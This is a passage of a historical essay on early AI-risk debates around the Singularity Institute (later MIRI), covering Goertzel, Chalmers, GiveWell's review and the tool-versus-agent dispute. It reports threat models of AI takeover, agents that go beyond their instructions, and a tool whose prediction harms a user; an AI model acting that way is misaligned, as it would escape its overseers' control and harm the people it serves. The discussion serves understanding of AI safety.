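2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose any respect for the real ones.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless its design was provably friendly, the result would very probably not respect people's right to exist.

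He found the first premise plausible and doubted the other three. He wrote that human values had changed a great deal over history and seemed robust to him. He thought a sudden takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. On the fourth premise, he didn't think anyone could yet estimate the odds.

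Goertzel also doubted that a proof of safety was possible. It would depend on current physics, which might turn out to be wrong, and on a precise definition of "safe", which nobody had. He suspected that any intelligent system with limited computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. As an alternative, he wanted researchers to build simple AGIs first, such as "artificial toddlers" and characters in video games, and study how they behaved. People could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to go on or pause. He was more afraid that "nasty humans" would misuse early AGI. He also argued that people would die if AGI were given up, because it could cure diseases, and joked that the cautious were "killing my grandma". IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics that Bostrom had co-founded, posted the whole essay.

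Goertzel's strongest point is that something being possible doesn't make it likely. But the Institute did not need the strong version he described to justify its research, since Bostrom's argument about future generations applies to small risks too. The strong version matters more to whether Goertzel should have stopped work, as his angry readers wanted. His plan also depends on the third premise being false, since nobody can take their time studying early systems if one of them might suddenly become far more capable. So far, progress has been gradual enough for researchers to do roughly what he proposed, though with language models instead of toddler-like AI systems.

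On LessWrong, much of the discussion was about whether a very intelligent AGI would be kind. One commenter argued that it would cooperate with people because it would lose too much by destroying a partner it could trade with forever. Others cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. If an AGI can make either a hundred computer chips or ten chairs in an hour, and a person can make either one chip or one chair, the AGI gives up ten chips for each chair it makes, while the person gives up only one. Both therefore gain if the person sells the AGI chairs for five chips each.

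The reply was that countries and companies trade because they usually can't turn each other into something more useful. An AGI might use the person's materials to build a machine that makes chairs faster. The principle shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than replacing them.

Goertzel took up the same question in a written debate with Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, published as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They agreed that AGI was likely within the century, that it might end humanity, and that a good outcome would require care. Goertzel felt that turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by Goertzel's goals, and that a machine could pursue it very intelligently.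 Goertzel's own working definition of intelligence, achieving complex goals in complex environments, supports Muehlhauser's answer.

Goertzel had better grounds for questioning how much LessWrong expected from probability theory. The usual proofs that a perfect reasoner must follow probability theory assume unlimited computing power, which no real mind has. Muehlhauser called it an ideal that real minds can approximate, but that doesn't show studying it helps people reach their goals. Goertzel also thought the typical member was already very rational and would do better to work on empathy, just as a weightlifter who can't read should learn to read. Muehlhauser wholeheartedly agreed that this was true of many members, and said he had taught social skills at the Institute's summer camps.

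The dispute continued for years, and Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, returned to it in a long review of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's books.

### David Chalmers and the philosophers

David Chalmers, a philosopher well known for his work on consciousness, gave the intelligence explosion its first long treatment in an academic philosophy paper. He had come across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. In 2009 he spoke on the subject at the Singularity Summit, and the next year he published his argument in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He used "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for something more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for something as far beyond the cleverest people as they are beyond a mouse:

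1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Possible obstacles include wars, shortages and a decision not to build the next machine. For the first premise, he argued that people could eventually copy a brain in a computer, or let intelligence evolve there. For the second, he argued that the methods that produced AI could probably be extended to produce somewhat greater intelligence. For the third, he assumed that a more intelligent system would be correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems.

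The journal published 26 responses, and Chalmers replied to them in *The Singularity* in 2012. He counted about four writers who thoroughly believed in a Singularity, about eleven who were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and about seven complete sceptics. Only three of the seven addressed his argument in detail. By his count, six of the eight AI researchers who wrote were favourable, a very different result from the AAAI panel's. They included Kurzweil and Goertzel, so the result reflects who accepts an invitation to write about the Singularity more than it reflects opinion in the field.

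The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked the third premise. He argued that if each generation of machines improves on the last by less and less, the total improvement may approach a limit, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... never gets past 2. Chalmers answered that he had defined each step as an improvement of at least a fixed size, which rules out such a series. This definition keeps the argument valid, but he acknowledged that a critic could then doubt that each generation would improve by that much. Hanson and Yudkowsky had been unable to resolve the same uncertainty in 2008.

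Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence was rising anyway. IQ scores had risen by about three points a decade, which Chalmers calculated would add 90 points in three centuries, enough for AI+ but far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. McDermott also thought that environmental disaster and nuclear war deserved more attention. Chalmers agreed that thousands or millions of people should work on other problems, but said that even a 1% chance of a Singularity within a century would justify a hundred people thinking hard about this one.

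Chalmers used the weakest premises he could, but the Institute's case required more than his conclusion. Someone could accept that AI++, his term for superintelligence, would arrive within a few centuries and still expect it to be friendly, or think it was too early for useful work. His paper helped mainly by making it respectable for philosophers to say which step of the argument was wrong.

### The comparison with religion

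Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, argued in *A Superlative Schema* (2007) that transhumanists had taken three attributes of God and given them technical names. Omniscience had become superintelligence, omnipotence had become greatly enhanced powers and very long life, and perfect goodness had become a world of limitless plenty. He thought these ideas got whatever sense they had from ordinary things like science, healthcare and public investment, and their emotional force from religion.

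His objection was mainly political, and he wrote that his critique was "not finally a critique about technology". He thought that dreams of a perfect future drew people away from democratic arguments about real technologies and towards a would-be elite, and he called the organised groups a "Robot Cult".

A commenter called Utilitarian tested this under another of Carrico's posts, *The Superlative Summary* (2007). He restated the critique in ten points and accepted several of them, including that literal immortality was almost certainly impossible, that enthusiasts such as Goertzel had made overconfident forecasts, and that libertarian dogma was common among transhumanists. But he pointed out that people take antibiotics and homeopathic remedies from similar motives, although only antibiotics work. Finding out whether AI is dangerous likewise requires examining the claims about AI, rather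 than the motives of the people who believe them.

Another commenter, jimf, replied that the members could not examine them impartially, because a cult treats its leader as infallible. Utilitarian said that he couldn't find a single leader among Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the rest, who regularly criticised one another. As evidence, jimf recalled a 2004 message on SL4 in which a member reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and said that no one there had seemed to find this strange. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of an amateur destroying the world this way was close to zero.

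The Christmas story matters to how far an outsider should trust the group, because taking it seriously showed poor judgement about how close AI was. Readers can check a written argument whoever wrote it, but a bare estimate, such as Bostrom's 25%, is only as reliable as the judgement behind it.

The religious scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison more carefully and with less hostility in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected a new one in which the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil, who hoped that people would leave their bodies for a life in computers. He also thought these promises helped win prestige and research money for robotics.

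The pattern fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky, who by then thought a good outcome would come only if people worked for it. Still, a Friendly AI that ends death and disease resembles a heavenly kingdom, and most early members had hoped for something like it. Geraci was explaining why the idea attracted people and did not claim to have shown that it was false.

A writer in The New Atlantis, a conservative-leaning journal about technology, attacked Michael Anissimov, the Institute's former advocacy director, on similar political grounds. Anissimov had written that if one country shut such projects down, they would move to another. The writer compared this attitude to that of the Communists and called it "the logic of crusading totalitarianism". That is a harsh charge to make against a small charity with no power over anyone. But in 2000 Yudkowsky had also planned to evade any regulation by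 moving abroad, and people who believe that everyone's survival depends on their project have a strong motive to ignore other people's objections.

### The press

The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on the video site Bloggingheads in 2008. Horgan said the interview went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a follower of Kurzweil. The same year, Horgan called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracted people from problems such as war and climate change.

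Horgan gave Yudkowsky a chance to answer several years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Unlike Kurzweil, Yudkowsky didn't think that anyone could predict the date of AI from the growth of computing power, that people would merge with machines, or that the future would turn out well by default. He told Horgan that you can't forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people", because some people will be escapist whether or not an AI can improve itself without limit. To find out whether there are goblins in the closet, he said, you should look in the closet rather than ask what sort of person believes in goblins.

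Yudkowsky then suggested some ways to look for evidence. He argued that if machines had trouble getting past the human level, chess programs should have improved more slowly once they reached it, and they hadn't. Horgan still found the belief preposterous, but he now called Yudkowsky "a stubbornly original theorist" and found him funny.

In July 2012 the New York Observer published a long report by Nitasha Tiku on the city's LessWrong group. Its title, "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", compared the group to a religion. Tiku wrote about the members' fear of AI and their social life, including their open relationships. The group did have these features, but that year's survey shows that they were not typical of LessWrong's members.

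The Institute had tried to look more respectable, with little success. Someone there complained on LessWrong that "nothing changes", even though the Institute had backed OpenCog in response to critics who used to say they wouldn't support an organisation that wrote no software.

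## 2009 to 2012: the Singularity Institute's finances and GiveWell's assessment

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, examined the Singularity Institute more thoroughly than any journalist had. It mostly recommended charities with measurable results, such as those working in international aid, but some of its readers also followed LessWrong and kept asking about the Institute. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Institute was a good place to donate. Its supporters could not dismiss him as someone who had never heard the argument, because he took the danger seriously.

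### What the Institute did with its money

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's Visiting Fellows programme, and some of Murray's colleagues. The programme brought people to live and work with the Institute for a few months. According to Karnofsky's notes, most fellows received only room and board, while Murray and two researchers also got $1,500 a month. The fellows were working on a model of Friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Murray's group said the programme had almost paid for itself through the donations it attracted. It was due to end that March, with a "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow in June.

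The notes give these approximate costs:

| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Fellows programme ($15,000 a month) | $180,000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon, researcher | $36,000 |

These items come to $406,000, out of total spending of about $500,000. The Institute had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel, which was between a third and a half of its income. The Singularity Summit made a small profit.

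The staff had a wide range of projects. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to publish the Institute's ideas in academic journals, and Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. Vassar wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", which had very little to do with AI. It would be a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on confusing subjects such as diet. He hoped the panel would be useful in itself and would also show that some people are unusually good at working out what is true.

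Karnofsky told them that he saw few achievements he would call impressive. He suggested that people with rare insights into AI should be able to make something harmless and useful along the way, such as software for speech recognition or translation. They answered that publishing general knowledge about building AGI could be dangerous. They also said they had often changed direction, abandoning work that might have impressed people, such as the programming language Flare. Their caution about publishing was consistent with their beliefs, but it meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether the institute was hiding dangerous insights or had none.

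The Institute also said it had no immediate plans for more money, though a full project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. GiveWell therefore had only to consider whether existing donors should keep giving.

### The theft of 2009

In 2009 the Institute lost $118,803 to theft, which was 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year and about what the fellows programme cost in eight months. In his long May 2012 review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Karnofsky called the theft a major failure of hiring, internal controls or both. He also complained that the Institute had never given a satisfactory public account of what had happened or how the case stood. Muehlhauser, the new executive director, agreed that both concerns were justified.

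Muehlhauser was even blunter in the discussion under the review. When someone argued that the Institute's recent improvements could not have happened without more funding, he replied that a donor database, a strategic plan, expense tracking and proper bookkeeping were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that the real problem had been "a gap in general rationality". From what he had heard, the Institute had started some monitoring of its funds only after the theft. When he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before.

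As a new manager, Muehlhauser had some reason to make the old management look as bad as possible. But he was admitting this in public, about an organisation that offered to teach people to be rational and whose founder was still his colleague.

### Pascal's mugging

Some supporters told GiveWell that the Institute's weaknesses hardly mattered. They said so much was at stake that even a tiny chance of success would make it the best charity in the world. Karnofsky thought this was a case of "Pascal's mugging", a problem Yudkowsky had named after Pascal's argument for believing in God.

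Suppose a stranger asks you for $5 and promises to save a quadrillion (10^15) lives by magic if you pay. You think there is only a one in a trillion (10^12) chance that he is telling the truth. Multiplying the number of lives by that probability gives an expected 1,000 lives saved for $5, which is far better than any ordinary charity can offer. If you lower the probability to one in 10^18, he can promise to save 10^24 lives, and the expected number rises to a million. He can always name a larger number, and you have no good way to find a probability small enough to cancel each one. Almost everyone is sure that you shouldn't pay, but the usual rule for making decisions under uncertainty seems to require it.

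An argument for donating to the Institute can easily take the same form. Given Bostrom's figure of 10^38 possible minds, a donation with a 1 in 10^30 chance of saving humanity's future would be worth a hundred million lives.

In the comments on the 2010 GiveWell post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that a low probability isn't enough to make something a Pascal's mugging. A voter in a swing state may have about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, yet voting can still be reasonable. An effort with the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lower the risk by one in a billion on average. With seven billion people alive, that is worth seven lives, even ignoring future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could do at least this much, but admitted that he couldn't show it.

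Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities as such, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He used the term "mugging" for cases where he had no idea of the probability except that it seemed very low, because people can't reliably tell one chance in a billion from one in 10^30. Beckstead answered that you can often be confident a probability is above some minimum without knowing exactly what it is. For example, he didn't know how likely the copper market was to do very well in thirty years, but he would put the odds at one in a thousand or better. Karnofsky said he couldn't set even a minimum for the Institute's chance of success.

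The calculation also assumes that the donation helps. Another reader asked what would happen if a charity trying to prevent the end of life caused it instead. If a donation is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, since it is very hard to know whether such a small effect would raise or lower the risk.

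In the 2011 interview, the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that they did not make the argument themselves, though others might make it on their behalf. Muehlhauser later wrote that they thought the probability of a large effect was not tiny at all. Both sides therefore agreed that the Institute needed a good case and a competent staff.

### Jaan Tallinn and the origin of tool AI

At the interview, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as their two most impressive supporters. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and had found none. Karnofsky decided to talk to him. They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged emails for six weeks (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also joined the call.

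Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" at 10% or more. He compared working on AI safety to trying to defuse a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for this comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they expected, and the steps they thought would defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone had built the internet, or even the computer.

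He then asked why a computer that could work out the results of different actions would have to carry any of them out. It could just report them. In the emails he sketched a program that would do this:

1. It works out what the user wants.
2. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. It scores each outcome by how well it meets the user's wishes.
4. It displays the best action, along with the predicted consequences, for the user to examine.

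Karnofsky called this "Google Maps AGI", because Google Maps also compares many routes and shows you the best one, but doesn't drive the car. In his review the following year, he called it a tool.

Tallinn thought the danger was in the second step, because a program that could predict the whole world would need nearly all the abilities of an AGI, and Karnofsky had not explained how to make those safe. Such a program might try to get more computers to answer an extremely hard question. Tallinn also pointed out that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked it for the best action and carried it out. A careless or malicious master program could keep asking what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. And if several teams had such tools, each would want to reduce the time its tool spent waiting for a human.

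Karnofsky accepted that adding a master program would probably be easy and that competition would create pressure. But he thought people had little reason to give up control. The owner of such a machine could ask it how to cure diseases or build weapons. An owner who wanted to take over the world would ignore the Institute's research on Friendliness, and one with good intentions would not need it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to your car so that it could drive the car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

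Karnofsky also thought that programmers would have to understand intelligence before they could build an AGI, because a machine could not learn it by trial and error without a perfect simulation of the world. He gave the example of chess, where the best programs had come from people who wrote the right algorithm. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, much as AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go, and beat one of the strongest programs of the older kind. Karnofsky had accepted that a machine could learn a game with simple rules by trial and error. However, language models have since acquired very general abilities by learning from text, and their developers still understand little of how they work.

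By the end, the two had found their main disagreement. Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance to the scenario in which the first AGI was a tool, had no harmful side effects and was never used to make another kind of AGI. He said it contained "too many ANDs". Karnofsky replied that this scenario was not exactly his position but close enough. He thought it most likely that specialised programs would make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. A year later he complained that the Institute's own scenario depended on too many things being true at once.

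### The review of May 2012

Karnofsky published his review only on LessWrong, whose members upvoted it heavily. He used only public information, showed Muehlhauser a draft, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. He made three main objections to the Institute's argument.

Karnofsky argued that even a "Friendly" AI would probably be a disaster. He asked readers to imagine that the Institute had designed a superintelligent AI, proved that its goals were safe and had a hundred of the world's best experts check the proof. He put the chance that switching it on would still end as badly as an unfriendly AI at more than 90%. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who had pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof, or their definition of "secure", was wrong. An AI's designers could also describe their values correctly without seeing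 that those values would lead to catastrophe. Or the AI could have good goals but a faulty picture of the world, and people might not notice until the AI had already changed a great deal. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct their mistakes, and by the Institute's own account there would be no second attempt.

Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for the 90%. But the objection was hard for the Institute to answer, because it had spent years explaining that small errors in an AI's goals would be fatal.

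**The Institute had ignored tool AI.** A tool and an agent may do the same calculation to find the best action, but the tool explains the result to a person while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky wrote that nearly all existing software could work as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its best answers and its confidence in each instead of speaking. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle", by which people at the Institute usually meant an AI that had its own goals and was confined by its makers. A tool would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to trick anybody. A very capable one could help people work out how to build a safe agent.

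He responded to the three answers he had usually heard. The first was that an AI able to improve itself must be an agent. He replied that programmers could stop the improvement after a set number of steps and keep the better tool. The second was that a tool might do something dangerous while collecting data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what to collect next. The third was that teams would build agents in a race for power. He thought that a team so reckless would not take the time to use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was better security.

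Karnofsky thought the Institute's scenario was too specific. Its research would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before ordinary software had transformed the world, and only if the AGI's intelligence and goals could be separated. He noted that developers usually judged a program like Apple's assistant Siri by whether it was helpful, so they might end up building in something like Friendliness as they made it more intelligent. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

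The second half of the review was about the organisation. Karnofsky had seen no statement from Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing its specific views, and after hearing both speak, he suspected that they disagreed with the Institute. He also thought the staff avoided tests they might fail, by setting vague goals such as publishing more papers and by paying more attention to people who already shared their views than to critics. They seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong, rationality training and popular books rather than the theory of Friendly AI.

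He was particularly bothered by the belief that people at the Institute were unusually rational. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but said that good essays about basketball don't prove that the writer can play. He would have been more convinced by successful businesses, major prizes or clear inventions. He feared that people who thought they were more rational than others would dismiss every criticism as the critic's faulty reasoning.

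Achievement is an imperfect test of judgement, since people can become rich through luck, and someone could reason well about a subject that offers no prizes. But the Institute was asking donors to trust its judgement on a question whose answer nobody could check for decades, so it needed evidence of good judgement elsewhere. The theft and the missing donor database were evidence of poor judgement.

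Karnofsky concluded that, for now, withholding money would probably help the Institute's mission more than giving it. He said donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations. He added that he liked the staff's sincerity and had a good impression of the new leadership.

### The Institute's replies

Muehlhauser conceded most of the criticism of the organisation. He had told Karnofsky before publication that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never answered in clear writing. He now agreed that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements, and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He also agreed that he and others there had often overestimated how rational they were. He defended the essays, the Harry Potter novel and the Summits, saying the Institute had needed to find supporters and money before it could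 hire a team of mathematicians. He thought it would be a mistake to deprive the Institute of funds just as it was improving.

He disputed the third objection. He wrote that machines would eventually do most tasks because they are easy to copy and modify, and that research on making them safe was therefore worth starting even without a sudden intelligence explosion.

He added that if programmers worked out how to build an AGI after computers had become very cheap, they might go from one copy to ten billion as fast as they could copy the software. This argument was stronger than the Institute's usual one because it depended on fewer assumptions. It was also vaguer about what the Institute should do, and Karnofsky addressed this in his reply.

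In his reply on tool AI, Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" sounds safe only because it is in English, and that the danger appears when someone tries to write the program. Karnofsky's sketch checked every possible action, which no computer can do. Even Google Maps has to search selectively. A tool that planned for the whole world would therefore have to invent its own ways of finding good plans, as computer scientists had done over thirty years to solve any Rubik's Cube in twenty moves. The user would see only the plans that this search found.

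He thought that explaining the plan would be just as hard. A chess computer's full explanation for recommending a move would include billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence that would cure cancer, people might have no way to check the claim. And a tool whose goal is to make accurate predictions might choose predictions that cause themselves to come true. In an example from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

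Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than a person could follow. None of the well-known people who had thought about dangerous AI, including Good, Minsky and Vinge, had proposed tools as the obvious solution, so he didn't think the Institute had been negligent. But he accepted that a tool that didn't modify itself was possible. The main dispute was over how much safety is gained when a person approves each plan. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in working this out exactly, and the Institute had no precise answer after more than ten years of work on AI safety.

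On the first objection, he said that a proof was never supposed to guarantee safety by itself, and that the hard part was choosing the right thing to prove. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could be 90% sure in advance that a hundred brilliant people would miss something. The question is fair, but it applies equally to the Institute's confidence that other people's designs would fail.

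Karnofsky thanked them both and mostly kept his position. If the Institute's purpose was now to reduce the risks of AI in general, rather than to develop one particular theory, he thought donors needed even more confidence in its staff, since there was less to measure them by. He also thought the Institute should compete with every charity that asks for donations, not only with other groups that worked on AI risk. On tool AI, he said that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions and that he saw no clear way to settle the matter.

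Karnofsky and Yudkowsky tried once to settle the dispute with mathematics. Karnofsky proposed a tool version of AIXI, a formula by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The tool would use AIXI's predictions and leave out its actions. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only what its own sensors will register next, and that it may do this using programs no human could interpret, so its predictions could not show anyone what was going to happen in the world. Karnofsky replied that programmers can usually build good displays for software that works differently from human thought.

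### How Karnofsky changed his mind

The two sides kept talking. Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed existential risk in January of that year, and Karnofsky said he preferred to think in terms of global catastrophic risks, without drawing a sharp line between extinction and other catastrophes. By then he was less sure of his criticism.

Two years later he explained why in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell and that he helped to run. In 2012 he had given most weight to the fact that almost no experts endorsed the Institute's argument. He had assumed that AI researchers knew of strong objections but weren't bothering to state them, and he thought the best of these was probably the difference between tools and agents.

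In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues turned out to be uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no particular reason for dismissing it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because it made much the same argument as the Institute, but it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky didn't find the critics convincing, and none of the researchers among them used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 persuaded him that the hidden objections did not exist.

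In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. AI safety combined technical and social problems that were nobody's job to study. He began to advocate funding work on it, and large grants followed.

He also had technical reasons, according to the longer Open Philanthropy account. He had learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and receives rewards for success, and this method seemed to make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He had expected a tool to show its reasoning, but the new neural networks were very hard to understand from the inside. He still thought the tool approach might work, but considered it less likely than before. He also said that MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, had become better run.

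Most of Karnofsky's reasons remove a ground for doubt without showing that the Institute was right. If experts have never thought about an argument, their silence isn't evidence either way. His reasons also don't answer his first objection, that a superintelligent AI with goals its makers had "proved" safe would probably be a disaster. He was also spending more time with effective altruists, and wrote that his growing respect for them had made him more inclined to trust arguments from their community. He acknowledged that he might have been wrong to change his mind.

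### The agents of 2025 and 2026

For a few years, language models seemed to confirm Karnofsky's prediction. The chatbots that became popular from late 2022 could write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject, but mostly they just displayed a response when a user asked for one. Their developers had not given them a single goal to pursue in the world. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, but the chatbots became very general without the sort of goals he had in mind.

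In 2025 and 2026 the leading companies were also selling agents, which are language models that choose an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, look at the result and then choose the next action, sometimes for hours. The software that connects the model to the outside world can be quite simple, much like the "master" program that Tallinn described in 2011. Companies also train the models by reinforcement learning to finish long tasks. They have commercial reasons to do this, because an agent that must ask permission for every step is slow and needs someone to watch it. AI companies use such agents to write much of their own code, as Tallinn had expected.

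Karnofsky was right that people could build a powerful tool, but wrong that they would be content with it. He had expected them to let software act only once they were very confident that it was safe, but companies have released agents that they knew would sometimes make serious mistakes or go beyond their instructions. The parent company of Google Maps, his favourite example, also owns Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis that many reasonable people find tempting.

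The agents don't fit the Institute's description very well either. Nobody wrote down a utility function for them or proved anything about it. Developers test them, fix what goes wrong and try again, which is closer to what Goertzel and Karnofsky had recommended. This approach works as long as the mistakes are small enough to survive and the developers can see them. Both conditions become harder to meet as agents take on longer, more complicated work. For example, a person who approves a plan of several thousand steps has probably not read most of it.

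## 2012 to 2018: new organisations, a new name and wider acceptance

When Karnofsky published his review in May 2012, the Singularity Institute was doing research, teaching rationality and running the Singularity Summit. By the end of January 2013, it had handed over the teaching, sold the Summit and changed its name.

### The Singularity Institute splits up

Teaching was the first of the Institute's activities to move to a separate organisation. The Institute had held rationality camps since 2011, and in July of that year its staff registered a charity for teaching, the Feynman Foundation, which they renamed the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in July 2012. Andrew Critch's *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* lists the founders as Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Critch himself. Salamon had worked for the Institute since 2008. According to a New York Times article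 quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found people dismissive of AI risk and bad at thinking about it, and Salamon volunteered to find a way around this.

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and singularity.org. Its press release named Kurzweil and Thiel as the Summit's founders, left out Yudkowsky, and didn't give the price. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Muehlhauser wrote there that the Institute had spent twelve years largely on building a movement, and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".

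Because of the sale, the Institute had to change its name. MIRI (2013) said in its 30 January announcement that it had asked researchers about possible names, and that they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded too narrow or "partisan". The name it chose, "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", sounded like a university department. A year later, in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that "we don't use the term 'singularity' anymore", because it had acquired too many meanings.

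Most members were pleased with the new name. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one said that when he mentioned the old name in the pub, people answered "ah, Kurzweil!" Another disliked the change but thought this might just be nostalgia. *The Singularity Wars*, a member's account from February 2013, described the Summit as always off-topic for the Institute, and a commenter said it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the Institute. Another commenter, who had seen the board minutes from Kurzweil's years as a director, suggested that because of a misunderstanding he hadn't known he was on the board for most of that time.

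Some members thought MIRI was giving up valuable research on strategy, meaning how AI was likely to develop and what anyone could usefully do about it. One complained that Yudkowsky and Shulman had left much of their thinking on strategy unwritten, so nobody else could check or build on it. Muehlhauser replied that most of MIRI's publications were about strategy and that it paid Shulman to work on little else.

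*MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) gives his reasons for cutting back. MIRI wrote that Oxford and Cambridge could do public outreach with a prestige it couldn't match, that very few people could do good strategic research, and that academics often rejected the assumptions behind it. A mathematician, by contrast, could work on a clearly stated problem without caring whether it mattered to humanity's survival. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented within hours.

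### What the mathematicians worked on

Suppose an AI replaces itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the result will be safe, and the new version will follow the same rule. The old version would therefore like to reason that whatever the new one proves to be safe really is safe. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a consistent system able to do ordinary arithmetic can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The AI therefore can't, in general, trust a successor that uses the same logic. It could trust one with weaker logic, but then each generation would have weaker logic than the last.

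MIRI called this the "Löbian obstacle". At its first workshop, in November 2012, Yudkowsky, Christiano and two other mathematicians spent a week on a related problem. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that such a system can't contain an exact definition of its own truth. The four replaced true and false with probabilities. One example is the sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 50%". If the system gave it 40% and had exact access to its own probabilities, the sentence would be true and the system should give it 100%. If it gave it 60%, the sentence would be false and the system should give it 0%. The system avoids this contradiction by giving the sentence exactly 50% and having access to its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly.

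In its *March Newsletter* (2013), MIRI reported what was apparently the first definition of truth that a system could use to reason about its own reasoning. MIRI said nobody had tried to get around Löb's theorem this way before. It expected later workshops to cost only about $5,000 each.

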